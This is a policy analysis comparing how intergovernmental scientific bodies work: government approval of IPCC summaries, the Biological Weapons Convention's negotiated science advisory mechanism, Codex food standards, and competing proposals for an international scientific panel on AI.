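Governments made the most disputed cuts in April 2014, when they approved the summary on ways to reduce emissions. The draft compared the emissions of countries grouped by income. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only a fixed list of developed countries had to cut emissions, and governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions feared that income groups would lead to new obligations for them, while developed countries wanted to replace the old categories. A contact group met over three days without agreeing. Governments then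 deleted the relevant paragraphs and, by Hughes's count, four figures.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts with final texts. It reports that three figures were removed and that the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, one of the section's authors, published his protest and the deleted text on his blog. Other authors published the missing figures in *Science*, whose editors asked whether the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, answered "no" but said he would have liked more agreement on how to evaluate past climate policies.

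That October, about 450 people met in Copenhagen to finish the synthesis report, which combined the findings of all three groups, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). Governments deleted a 156-word box on evidence relevant to the climate convention's central aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. They also nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, later wrote that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

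In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, De Pryck (2021) concludes that delegates and authors reached consensus on that summary as a whole, through compromises at many stages, and not on each statement. A government may therefore tolerate a sentence it dislikes because it got its way elsewhere, so it is risky to treat any one sentence as something all governments believe.

Other disputed passages in the same assessment grew longer. In the summary on physical science, the discussion of an apparent slowdown in warming more than doubled in length, and the findings on cumulative emissions went from 145 words to 275. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed the emphasis on cumulative emissions, which implies a limited "carbon budget" for the world. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2021) shows that the summary's authors knew from review comments and rumours to expect this opposition,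 and took particular care over the evidence behind each sentence. The findings on cumulative emissions were reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

These cases suggest that governments are most likely to delete text that compares countries or judges their policies. Findings about the physical climate tend to stay in, often with added explanation or qualification.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

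The authors control the evidence but not when the reports are published. Since 2024, governments have been unable to agree when the three main reports of the seventh assessment should appear. Many want all three in time for the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

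There is a reasonable case for a later date. Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, a Third World Network article, that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Under all four schedules that governments discussed in Addis Ababa in October 2026, at most the physical science report would be ready by then. The fastest schedule would publish the other two reports in July and September, in time for negotiators to use them at the closing conference but after the technical experts had finished.

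The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. Governments also failed to agree on a budget, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. They resumed online in December and approved a 2027 budget early on the 4th, but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

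Skea had said in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have got one without persuading the others. Under a consensus rule, a minority can delay a decision by continuing to object. Anyone designing a body with a plenary of states could avoid this by fixing the publication dates in its founding document.

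The American withdrawal has made the budget harder to settle. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the withdrawal had put the IPCC's finances under significant pressure. It also removes a government that used to be one of the most active in approval sessions. American scientists can still write the reports without a US seat in the plenary, because observer organisations may nominate authors, and a group of American universities formed in 2025 to do this. However, the scientists may struggle to find money for travel.

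### How IPBES differs

IPBES copied the IPCC's basic arrangement. Its plenary elects a panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region, who select the authors and oversee the scientific work. The panel sits between the governments and the authors, a role similar to that of the IPCC's leadership, although the IPCC's leaders also chair the approval sessions.

Delegates at IPBES also argue over words. Hannah Hughes and Alice Vadrot described in 2019 how governments contested the term "biocultural diversity" in the summary on pollinators. The term links the variety of living things to the variety of human cultures. But IPBES assesses subjects such as pollinators and invasive species separately, and its plenary can approve one report while others are still in preparation, so a dispute over one subject is less likely to delay the rest. The American withdrawal announced in January 2026 threatens the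 IPBES budget too.

### Weaker findings or firmer commitments

Critics say government approval weakens the science. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, for example, used Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of the 2023 synthesis session to argue that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fossil fuel producers had diluted the report's message. Defenders reply that governments cannot easily reject findings they have approved.

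The best data on the charge come from Mach and colleagues, who examined eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Each summary grew by 17 to 53 per cent between the draft sent to governments and the final version. Even in the disputed 2014 summary on cutting emissions, deletions came to only about one word for every three added. In the summary on impacts, authors made 598 of the 886 changes before the session began, in response to written comments. The changes made during the session mostly added examples, explanation and points relevant to policy, or shifted the emphasis. Only about 6 per cent of the purposes the researchers assigned to these changes concerned how strongly a statement was qualified.

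This is good evidence that approval does not usually remove findings, but weaker evidence that the important ones survive intact, because changing one word can matter more than adding a hundred examples. The researchers also had an interest in the result. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group on impacts, and they classified the changes to its summary themselves.

Government objections sometimes weaken the text and sometimes fail. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the statement that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the phrase stayed in. Later that year, an author reportedly walked out after objections from the same two countries lowered the certainty of a statement in the summary on impacts. Extra length can also weaken a message. During the sixth assessment, the summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages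 to 53, and Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times to insert "unabated" in sentences about emissions or fossil fuels, which would limit those statements to fuels burned without capturing the carbon.

Comparing drafts also misses anything the authors left out because they expected an objection. De Pryck notes that such self-censorship happens. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one lead author's experience, suggests that repeated rounds of criticism may lead authors to avoid clear statements. Nobody has measured how much authors leave out this way, and it could be more than governments delete in public.

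Approval has not reliably committed governments that wanted to distance themselves from a report's findings. After approving the 2018 summary on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement of all its findings. Two months later, in Katowice, it refused to welcome the report. Approval also does not ensure that politicians at home know what their delegates agreed to. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) found this lack of knowledge among parliamentarians in Britain, which has taken an unusually active part in approval sessions.

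Approval seems to help when governments negotiate in good faith. They generally expect not to reopen an approved finding in the climate talks, which saves time. Delegates who have questioned the authors for a week also go home understanding the report better. Campaigners cite the summaries in court, where a government will find it awkward to attack a text it approved.

But governments can become bound by text they never negotiated. The IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions included a table suggesting that developed countries cut theirs by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 to meet an ambitious climate goal. The table was in a chapter, not in the summary for policymakers, and the Dutch government accepted the chapter with the rest of the report without going through it line by line. Negotiators took the table to the Bali talks that year, but governments declined to adopt the range as a target. In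 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2020, relying on that range and on later UN decisions that had repeated it.

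## Combining an open body with a small committee: the Biological Weapons Convention

Since 2023, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been negotiating a scientific body that would combine an open group, in which every state has a seat, with a committee of up to 25 specialists. The desertification convention reached a similar arrangement by adding a panel to an existing committee, but these governments are designing both parts at once. They also have less institutional support than the OPCW's members, because their treaty has no director-general to choose scientific advisers and put questions to them, and its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has only four staff. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block any part of the design.

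### Forty years of proposals

The treaty requires its review conferences, held about every five years, to take new science into account. At the first, in 1980, Argentina proposed evaluating scientific developments periodically. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany suggested a group of scientific experts in 1986, and the European Union suggested an advisory panel in 2001. Governments agreed only to discuss science at open meetings of experts.

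The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, examined those meetings in 2016, and Revill and colleagues list the faults it found. Besides the rigid agendas and the many non-specialists, it was hard to get invited scientists to explain what their research meant for the treaty. Delegates struggled to bring what they heard at side events into the formal proceedings, and states that asked specific questions did not get answers. Limiting the seats would reduce the number of non-specialists, but it would not get states' questions answered. That requires someone with a duty to reply in writing to written questions, and an open body could assign that duty too.

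Several governments proposed replacements that year. Russia wanted a committee of 20, appointed by the treaty's three regional groups for five years. The United States wanted to let every state nominate experts, but only one or two each to keep the body manageable. Britain proposed a group of government experts that would take its tasks from the annual Meeting of States Parties. Finland, Norway and Sweden also favoured an open process, while Spain wanted a purely technical body, independent of politics. Iran was more interested in using scientific reviews to spread knowledge and technology.

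The president of the 2016 review conference included an open model in his compromise text, but governments did not adopt it. In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed their 21-seat forum, with a roster of up to 20 further experts from each regional group. Sweden, which had backed an open body in 2016, was now backing a limited one. Russia and Germany, from different regional groups, had both settled on about 20 seats. Preferences about membership did not follow the usual alliances, which left some room for a compromise.

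### What governments told the UN's researchers

The 2021 survey by Revill and colleagues is the best record of what governments wanted before the current talks, though only 42 of the 183 parties replied. Those 42 included 17 Western states, more than half of the Western group, but only 18 non-aligned states, about one in seven of the non-aligned group.

Of the 41 states that answered the question on size, 23 preferred limited participation, mostly with 10 to 30 members, and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Western states disagreed among themselves, as did non-aligned states. One respondent considered open participation a right, writing that all parties may take part in "any discussion under the convention". A small panel had substantial support, but the 23 states that wanted one were only an eighth of the treaty's membership, so the answers don't show that most governments would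 accept it.

The regional groups disagreed more clearly about what the body was for. Sixteen of 17 non-aligned states called international cooperation an important or essential subject for it, but only seven of 16 Western states did. The few governments that saw little need for a scientific body explained that the treaty had no verification system, or that it first needed an institution to carry out Article X, which promises cooperation on the peaceful uses of biology. Negotiators have since tied the scientific body to a separate mechanism for cooperation and assistance, and in August 2026 they reordered paragraphs so that the two texts would match. A government unhappy with the cooperation mechanism can therefore hold up the scientific body.

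Respondents also said who should choose the topics. Thirty-three of 37 thought states should have an important or essential role in this, and 33 of 39 thought the same of the body's members. These answers are compatible if states set broad themes and the members choose the questions. But Revill and colleagues doubted that governments would accept letting the body's members choose, even within a framework that states had agreed.

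### Three models and what they would cost

Revill and colleagues estimated that a limited panel would cost $405,090 a year, an open body $319,030 and a hybrid of the two $399,873. The estimate for the open body is the lowest, but it covers travel for only 20 experts, at $4,120 each. If many more states sent experts, the treaty's budget or the experts' own governments would have to pay for the extra travel.

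Without travel, the open body would cost $236,630. The table adds the fare for different numbers of experts.

| Experts travelling | Full yearly cost of the open body |
|---|---|
| 20 | $319,030 |
| 41 | $405,550 |
| 100 | $648,630 |
| 183 | $990,590 |

The open body costs more than the limited panel once 41 experts attend, and 60 per cent more with one expert from each of 100 states. The estimate for the hybrid cannot include travel for every state either, since flying in 183 experts would cost $753,960, nearly twice the hybrid's budget.

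The three totals therefore show what the treaty's common budget might pay, not the full cost of each design. The difference matters most to poor countries. A rich state can easily pay $4,120 to send a specialist, but a small health ministry may send its Geneva diplomat instead, and the open body then loses the expertise it was supposed to attract. Even $990,590 is a small sum for most governments to share, so the total is a weak reason for choosing one design over another, and who pays for the seats matters much more.

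### A rehearsal in Trieste

Science academies rehearsed a two-level review in 2023 and 2024, first in an open online session and then with 38 participants in Trieste, Italy. Holding the first stage online is a sensible way to hear from many countries, and it saves the travel money for the smaller group that has to work on the findings in detail.

The second stage had one and a half times as many people as the 25-member committee that governments are now considering, so it is only a rough guide to how that committee would work. A rehearsal also tests procedures better than it tests politics. It can show whether the second group gets usable material from the first, but no government has to accept the resulting text, which removes most of the reasons a delegate might block a sentence.

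### The design under negotiation

The 2022 review conference set up a Working Group, open to all parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair issued that October, contains a complete design for a "Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism". Delegates have since changed some of the rules but kept the structure.

| | Review Group | Reporting Committee | Temporary working groups |
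|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert per state | Up to 25 | Up to 15 |
| Who nominates | Each state | States | The group's chair |
| Who approves the members | Each state | Review conference | States, unless one objects |
| Meetings | Four days a year | Two a year, of three days each | As needed |
| Output | Broad review of the topics | Findings and recommendations | Report on one question |

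In the October 2025 draft, the Review Group meets first and passes its review to the Reporting Committee, which takes it into account when writing its own report. Members of both serve as individuals and must be citizens of a state party. The committee can recruit from universities, companies, and defence and military organisations, and this list closely follows the rules of the OPCW board. Both bodies meet in closed session and work by consensus, but their reports must include minority views.

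Consensus is less restrictive under this rule than it sounds, because members who disagree about how dangerous a technique is can still agree on a text that describes both opinions. A member determined to block a report could still refuse, but would have to object to an accurate account of their own position.

The draft makes it difficult to respond quickly. Suppose researchers publish a worrying technique in January. The annual meeting of governments could assign the topic that December, the Review Group would discuss it by March, and the committee would meet twice after that. Governments would receive the findings the following December, 23 months after publication. A temporary working group might be faster, but it would need money and would have to go through two "silence procedures", one to create the group and one to approve its members. In a silence procedure, a proposal passes if no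 state objects before a deadline, so any government could block the group at either stage.

Appointments are another weak point. The draft gives members of the mechanism three-year terms in general but leaves the length of committee terms blank. Only the review conference can appoint the committee, and it meets every five years, so a three-year term could run out two years before the next conference. Five-year terms would fit the calendar, but all 25 seats could then become vacant together, as most of the OPCW board's seats nearly did. If a review conference broke down, as sometimes happens, there might be no committee.

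Letting the annual meeting appoint some members would solve both problems, but several governments do not want to give that meeting more power. In August 2026 delegates agreed on a narrower solution for seats that become vacant early. States would meet "informally" to choose a replacement, which avoids paying for a formal session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by Richard Guthrie, a longtime observer of the treaty.

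The draft would pay for committee members to take part from the treaty's common budget, but it includes no such funding for experts in the Review Group. The October 2025 text would have let those experts attend online. In August 2026 delegates accepted a Russian proposal that both bodies meet in person in Geneva, and kept informal online meetings only for the committee. This probably makes the Review Group less open in practice. The August session itself relied on sponsorship from five governments and the European Union to bring 33 experts from developing countries.

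The staffing figures in the October 2025 draft are also inconsistent. One annex gives the scientific mechanism three new full-time staff. Another gives the whole secretariat three new posts to cover this mechanism, the one on cooperation and several other tasks. The committee would meet in person for only six days a year, so its staff would have to do much of the preparation, and one person could do less of it than three.

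### Reporting every year or every five years

Under the October 2025 draft, the committee's report and the open group's review both go to the annual Meeting of States Parties. By August 2026, delegates disagreed so strongly about that meeting's powers that the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, set the subject aside. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* shows that it came up anyway when delegates discussed who should receive the reports.

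The United States proposed that the committee report to the annual meeting. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea supported this, and Singapore wanted annual reports in some form. The British delegate said that saving up five annual reports for a review conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama pointed out that nobody expected to wait five years to approve cooperation projects.

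Russia replied that the treaty gives the task of considering new science to the review conference, and that more reports would overburden the committee. Cuba also rejected sending the reports to the annual meeting. Iran wanted the committee to send a consolidated report to the open group in the year before a review conference, and the open group to send the conference its own advice. Germany pointed out that the open group meets before the committee each year, so it might have no meeting left at which to consider the report.

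The Russian argument about the treaty is not very convincing. Article XII requires the review conference to take new science into account, but it does not prevent governments from hearing about that science earlier. Russia and its supporters may have been more worried about what an annual meeting would do with the advice. If the meeting received recommendations every year, it could start acting on them each time, and a government wary of new obligations would rather face that discussion once every five years.

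A misunderstanding also held up the debate. The chair asked whether delegates could "remove the brackets" around a phrase that reserved the reports for the review conference. He and Russia took this to mean keeping the phrase, but Britain, France, Panama and South Korea had not realised they were agreeing to keep it. The chair complained that they had lost half an hour for nothing.

A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. According to CBW Events, the Review Group will report to the states every year, and the review conference will receive a compilation covering five years. This largely meets the British objection and avoids mentioning the annual meeting.

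Under the compromise, however, the mechanism reports to governments through the open group. If that group can rewrite the committee's findings, an expert acting on government instructions could weaken them, and the small committee would lose much of its purpose. A rule like the OPCW's for temporary working groups would prevent this by letting experts from every state comment on the committee's report but not change it.

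### The order of work in food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, also combines an open body with small committees, but in a different order. The Commission belongs to two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the WHO, and has nearly 190 members. Its government delegates decide which substances need attention. Independent committees, including one on food additives that dates from 1956, then assess the evidence. The agencies choose the committees' experts, who serve as individuals. Their assessment goes back to the government delegates, who decide whether to adopt a standard.

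Governments therefore control the stages before and after the experts' work, but they do not write their own scientific review first. The long dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, shows how this process works when governments disagree. The expert committee concluded in 2004 that people could safely eat small residues. The European Union, China and others opposed a standard that would make it harder to keep out meat from treated animals, and the Commission could not agree for years. In 2010 the experts examined new data from China and kept their recommended limits. The Commission adopted these in 2012 by 69 votes to 67.

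The vote was too narrow to settle the politics, and several large markets continued to ban the drug. Critics of the science also reasonably complained that the main study in humans had only six volunteers. But different people had dealt with the evidence and with trade, so everyone could tell the two arguments apart.

The biological weapons draft would make this harder to see. An open group of experts chosen by governments would review the science first, a smaller group would review it again, and the open group would then report to the states. Having the open group go first can identify local concerns and make governments more willing to listen. But the group could do both by proposing questions and evidence, without negotiating a review by consensus. The Codex Commission can also vote when its members fail to agree, which the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are very unlikely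 to accept.

### Who answers for an undeclared interest

Delegates have agreed for some time that the experts should serve as individuals, but a discussion on 18 August 2026 showed how differently they understood this. They were considering a paragraph that asked members to declare conflicts of interest to the secretariat. The chair saw "no teeth" in the paragraph. He asked what would happen if a scientist hid shares in a large biological company, and whether the group should blame the scientist or the government that had chosen the scientist.

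Russia wanted to delete it. Its delegate argued that a government is responsible for its expert, so the government's choice is already the best guarantee, and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Cuba said that nobody could verify the declarations. India, which mentioned concerns about similar rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention, suggested making the declarations voluntary, so that a missing one could not be used to disqualify someone.

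Canada's delegate, who had a scientific background, said that scientists routinely declare such interests and that a declaration is not an accusation. The United States added that people with relevant experience often have some conflict, and that governments should know about it when they weigh the advice. Poland said it had never seen a state abuse the OPCW's rule for questioning a member's impartiality. France proposed that experts declare their interests before appointment, when states could still reconsider, and Peru wanted them to update their declarations throughout their terms. The United Nations recorded no agreement on any of these points, and the chair asked for volunteers to find new wording.

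The Russian position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with experts serving in a personal capacity. A government that answers for everything its expert does has reason to supervise that expert closely. Cuba is right that a secretariat of four people cannot investigate anyone's shareholdings. But a declaration can be useful without an investigation, because a scientist who lies in writing risks much more than one who was never asked. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, notes that an expert who makes a false one could lose later appointments and funding.

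The BWC Working Group's draft from ten months earlier, October 2025, also contained an answer to the chair's question. A member would disclose a conflict of interest to the chair of the mechanism, who would inform the other members and could ask the person to stay out of a discussion. Any state or member could report someone else's undisclosed interest. The chair and vice-chairs could suspend or dismiss a member who breached the code of conduct. Germany reminded the August meeting that negotiators had since deleted language on this problem. Britain suggested restoring a mild version, in which the chair of the relevant body would review the membership of anyone who had submitted a false or incomplete statement.

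The French amendment seems the most useful of these proposals for the Reporting Committee. Governments could compare declarations when choosing the 25 members, without having to punish anyone. This would work only if every government could read the declarations. The August wording refers to transparency among the members, so the states receiving the advice would be unable to judge it in the way the United States described.

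### Regional and gender balance

Delegates came closer to agreement on geography than on gender. The August text said experts should be chosen "with due reflection of equitable geographic distribution". Niger wanted it to say "reflecting equitable geographical representation", because the original wording required only an effort and Niger wanted a result. Algeria, Cuba, Iran, Panama, South Africa and Thailand were among the countries that supported the reference to representation.

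Many of the same countries also wanted the words "gender balance", which the chair described as standard UN language. Russia and Iran preferred a reference to equal opportunities for men and women to take part, a weaker requirement because a committee of 25 men could meet it if women had been free to apply. China could accept either. The United States wanted no mention of geography or gender. It alone refused to join a consensus, and it did not explain why.

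Even Niger's stronger wording would leave the review conference with the difficult task of dividing the 25 seats, because "equitable" has no agreed meaning. Dividing them in proportion to the size of the regional groups would give the non-aligned group 18, while an equal division would give it about eight. The conference would also have to cover virology, toxins, DNA synthesis and computing by choosing only from the people governments had nominated.

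The open group eases this problem somewhat. Since every state can have an expert there, a state without a seat on the committee can still take part. That may allow the conference to give more weight to expertise when it fills the committee, provided that governments think the open group is worth attending.

### Consensus and the last scheduled session

The other subject the chair set aside in August was the role of consensus. The dispute includes how the mechanism would choose its leaders and how governments would renew its mandate. In the October 2025 draft, the annual meeting appoints the chair and two vice-chairs. In a later version, the Review Group chooses them from its own members. This moves the decision from diplomats to experts, but if the experts need consensus, any one of them could block the appointment of new leaders.

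Renewal matters even more, because the mandate would expire unless the next review conference extended it. Delegates disagree over whether to add the words "by consensus", which would let any government end the mechanism after five years by declining to agree. Consensus protects a state with few allies from being outvoted, and the parties have always made decisions this way. But they could keep consensus and have the mechanism continue until they agreed to close it. The October 2025 draft already does this for the secretariat, which would operate "unless decided otherwise".

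The negotiations show how a single state can hold up agreement under this rule. Delegates highlight text in yellow when they have agreed on it informally and in green when they accept it in a formal meeting. On 18 August Russia repeatedly refused to formally accept yellow passages on the scientific mechanism. One of them would have let the review conference name up to ten reserve experts. Russia raised no objection to the idea, but was waiting for another delegation to accept a paragraph in a different annex.

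The next day the chair sent delegates into parallel small groups, which made faster progress. But some delegations had only one person available and told Guthrie privately that they could not follow everything, so it was harder for them to help design what was meant to be an inclusive body.

CBW Events reported in December 2025 that delegates had formally agreed on about half of the draft report. By the end of August 2026, 93.5 per cent was green or yellow. The talks were probably further from success than this figure suggests, because the remaining text included the hardest disputes. Even green text commits nobody until governments adopt the whole report. Most delegations broadly supported the report, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States opposed several points in August.

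Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement in December. The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and runs until the 11th. In a video message on the opening day, Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still has no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

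If delegates adopt the report, the review conference in 2027 can decide whether to create the mechanism. The chair has urged them to word their recommendations so that the conference can put some into effect at once, because otherwise the recommendations might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks if delegates fail to adopt the report. He reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder about using a different forum. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could support scientific advice for investigations of alleged attacks. The protocol contains no promise of cooperation like Article X, so governments could create a scientific body there without also negotiating a matching mechanism for cooperation.

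## Proposals for an international scientific body on AI

Governments discussed a scientific body on AI before there was any global AI treaty for it to serve, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention is half a century old and still has no scientific advisory body. Canada and France proposed an AI body in 2018, seven years before the UN created its panel, and others have since proposed several more. Most of these proposals cite the IPCC as a model, but few copy the rules that give governments control over the IPCC's text.

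### The Canadian and French panel

Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced in June 2018 that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate from the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports at its members' request, with help from scientists, companies, civil society and governments. The subjects ranged from technical advances to cultural diversity. The mandate did not specify the number of seats or who would approve reports. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) added a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts.

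The founders wanted a common reference point for AI policy, like the one the IPCC provides for climate policy. By January 2020 every G7 government except the United States had joined, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. When the United States joined that May, The Next Web (2020) reported that American officials had feared the group would harm American technology companies, although its recommendations would not be binding. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) adds that the United States wanted to shape the body and build a coalition that would isolate China.

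Brookings also reports that American membership led to a new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. But WIRED was already using the new name in January, so the founders probably dropped the old one to attract the United States.

GPAI began with 15 members. According to IndiaAI, its experts served as individuals, and its Executive Council appointed up to six per member for three-year terms. In *Expert participation*, GPAI asked them to volunteer six to eight hours a month, or about two working weeks a year. That is very little time to write a scientific assessment.

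Brookings blames GPAI's difficulties on its structure, budget and mission. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members felt the two founders controlled the work. Foreign governments found it nearly impossible to fund those centres, and staff turned over often. Many experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted governments would make policy and the experts would supply practical tools. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

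Brookings defends GPAI by noting that its membership had nearly doubled to 29 by then, and concludes that a small body can become more inclusive over time. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the European Union, along with more than 500 experts. The members' representatives endorse policy outputs in a plenary. But much of the recent growth came from the merger. China is still not a member, and Senegal is the only African country on the list. New members must pay €20,000 a year and show that they can nominate people who know enough about AI. Countries with the fewest researchers will find the nomination requirement hardest to meet.

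### Calls for an IPCC for AI

Proposals for an AI body modelled on the IPCC returned after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a similar body on the risks and benefits of AI that would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts. A month later, in the *Financial Times*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and then head of another AI company, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed a panel on AI safety. They wanted researchers to lead it and no diplomats to take part. Neither plan closely resembled the IPCC, where companies have no seats and governments elect the leaders and approve the summaries.

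Ho, Barnhart and colleagues had already described a Commission on Frontier AI in more detail in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). States would be broadly represented in its main decision-making bodies, and its working groups would consist mainly of scientists. The design borrows from the IPCC, IPBES and the scientific panel of the Montreal Protocol. Ho and colleagues argued that governments may need to act on some dangers before they materialise, which is difficult while experts disagree about what the dangers are. They wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers, and suggested line-by-line approval only if legitimacy was the main concern.

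They also raised the most serious objection to their plan, that the commission would have had little research to assess. The IPCC's latest report on physical science had 234 authors, who drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was no comparable body of research on advanced AI risks. Without an established discipline behind them, experts nominated by states would find it harder to resist political pressure.

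Ho and colleagues replied that the commission could hold workshops, publish research agendas and write a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES did. These steps would ease the shortage of research but do much less about the politics. They conceded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that less formal panels of scientists might suit such a fast-moving field better.

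### Two reports or one

By August 2024 the British government had commissioned independent scientists to write what became the International AI Safety Report, and governments were negotiating over a UN panel. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on an expert workshop to ask how the two efforts should fit together. They concluded that no single body could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to every government.

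One proposal called for two reports. Scientists and governments would write the first together at the UN over several years, roughly as the IPCC does, covering a wide range of risks and benefits. A separate organisation would publish the second at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text of this second report, and governments might endorse its list of questions but would not approve the answers.

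They considered UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, as a lighter model but thought it would work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR avoids discussing the economic benefits of nuclear technology. They also warned that even the IPCC model might be too ambitious, since bodies later modeled on it have not gained the same influence.

None of their three candidates to host the yearly report was ideal:

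- The network of national AI safety institutes had close ties to the companies but included few countries. China had no official institute, although Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that five Chinese institutions did similar work between them.
- The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports and a reputation as a club of rich nations.
- The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was more independent but often depended on funding for single projects.

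Two reports may disagree, and governments may cite whichever one suits them. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN formally request the faster, yearly report, and that the groups writing the two reports share some experts without making either publication wait for the other. This should reduce contradictions, but states that had no part in the yearly report could still reject it as someone else's work.

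The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members Guterres had appointed as individuals, recommended a single UN panel in its September 2024 report. The panel's independent experts would serve voluntarily and in a personal capacity. They would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter papers in between. The advisory body was especially concerned about countries being left out. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

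Pouget and colleagues had warned a month earlier that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the treatment of risks and fail to win the commitment that comes from involving governments. The advisory body partly addressed this concern, because it also proposed a separate dialogue in which governments would discuss AI policy. Both proposals went into the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted that month, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). The dialogue lets governments respond to the science but does not require them to accept any of it.

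### A conference in place of a panel

Bommasani proposed in 2025 that scientists organise the work themselves through NeurIPS, a yearly AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He called the International AI Safety Report, to which he had contributed, the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. But he argued that nobody was responsible for getting researchers to resolve their remaining disagreements.

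He suggested starting with low-cost trials, including a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views. The first subjects could be which safety tests are trustworthy and whether laws should single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. He adopted the IPCC's broad participation, use of discussion instead of voting, and standard terms for uncertainty. He left out the governments, which might let NeurIPS report quickly but would leave no government with a stake in the result.

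Bommasani expected some researchers to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business and others that the field is too divided. He answered that the conference has often widened its scope, and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before they reached consensus. He also pointed out that people with very different views of AI's future can agree on how to measure it. That is a good reason to begin with safety tests, because both sides need reliable ones.

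A footnote in Bommasani's paper mentions a more serious problem, that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding. He thought the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. This seems too optimistic, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, while a finding about regulation could affect most of the conference's large sponsors at once.

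The table compares the proposals. Most of them left the number of seats open.

| Proposal | Who sits | Who chooses them | Who approves the text | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian and French panel, 2018 | Scientists, companies, civil society and governments | Not settled | Not settled | AI and its effects in general |
| Commission on Frontier AI, 2023 | States in the main bodies, mostly scientists in working groups | States nominate the experts if it follows the IPCC | Possibly states and scientists together | Risks and opportunities |
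| Pouget and colleagues' UN report, 2024 | States and scientists | For states to negotiate | States, with the scientists | Risks and benefits |
| Pouget and colleagues' yearly report, 2024 | Independent academics | Not settled | The academics | Risks of advanced AI |
| UN advisory body's panel, 2024 | Individual experts | Settled in later talks among states | The panel | Risks and opportunities |
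| NeurIPS, 2025 | AI researchers | Not settled | Not settled | Technical questions that affect policy |

### What the proposals disagree about

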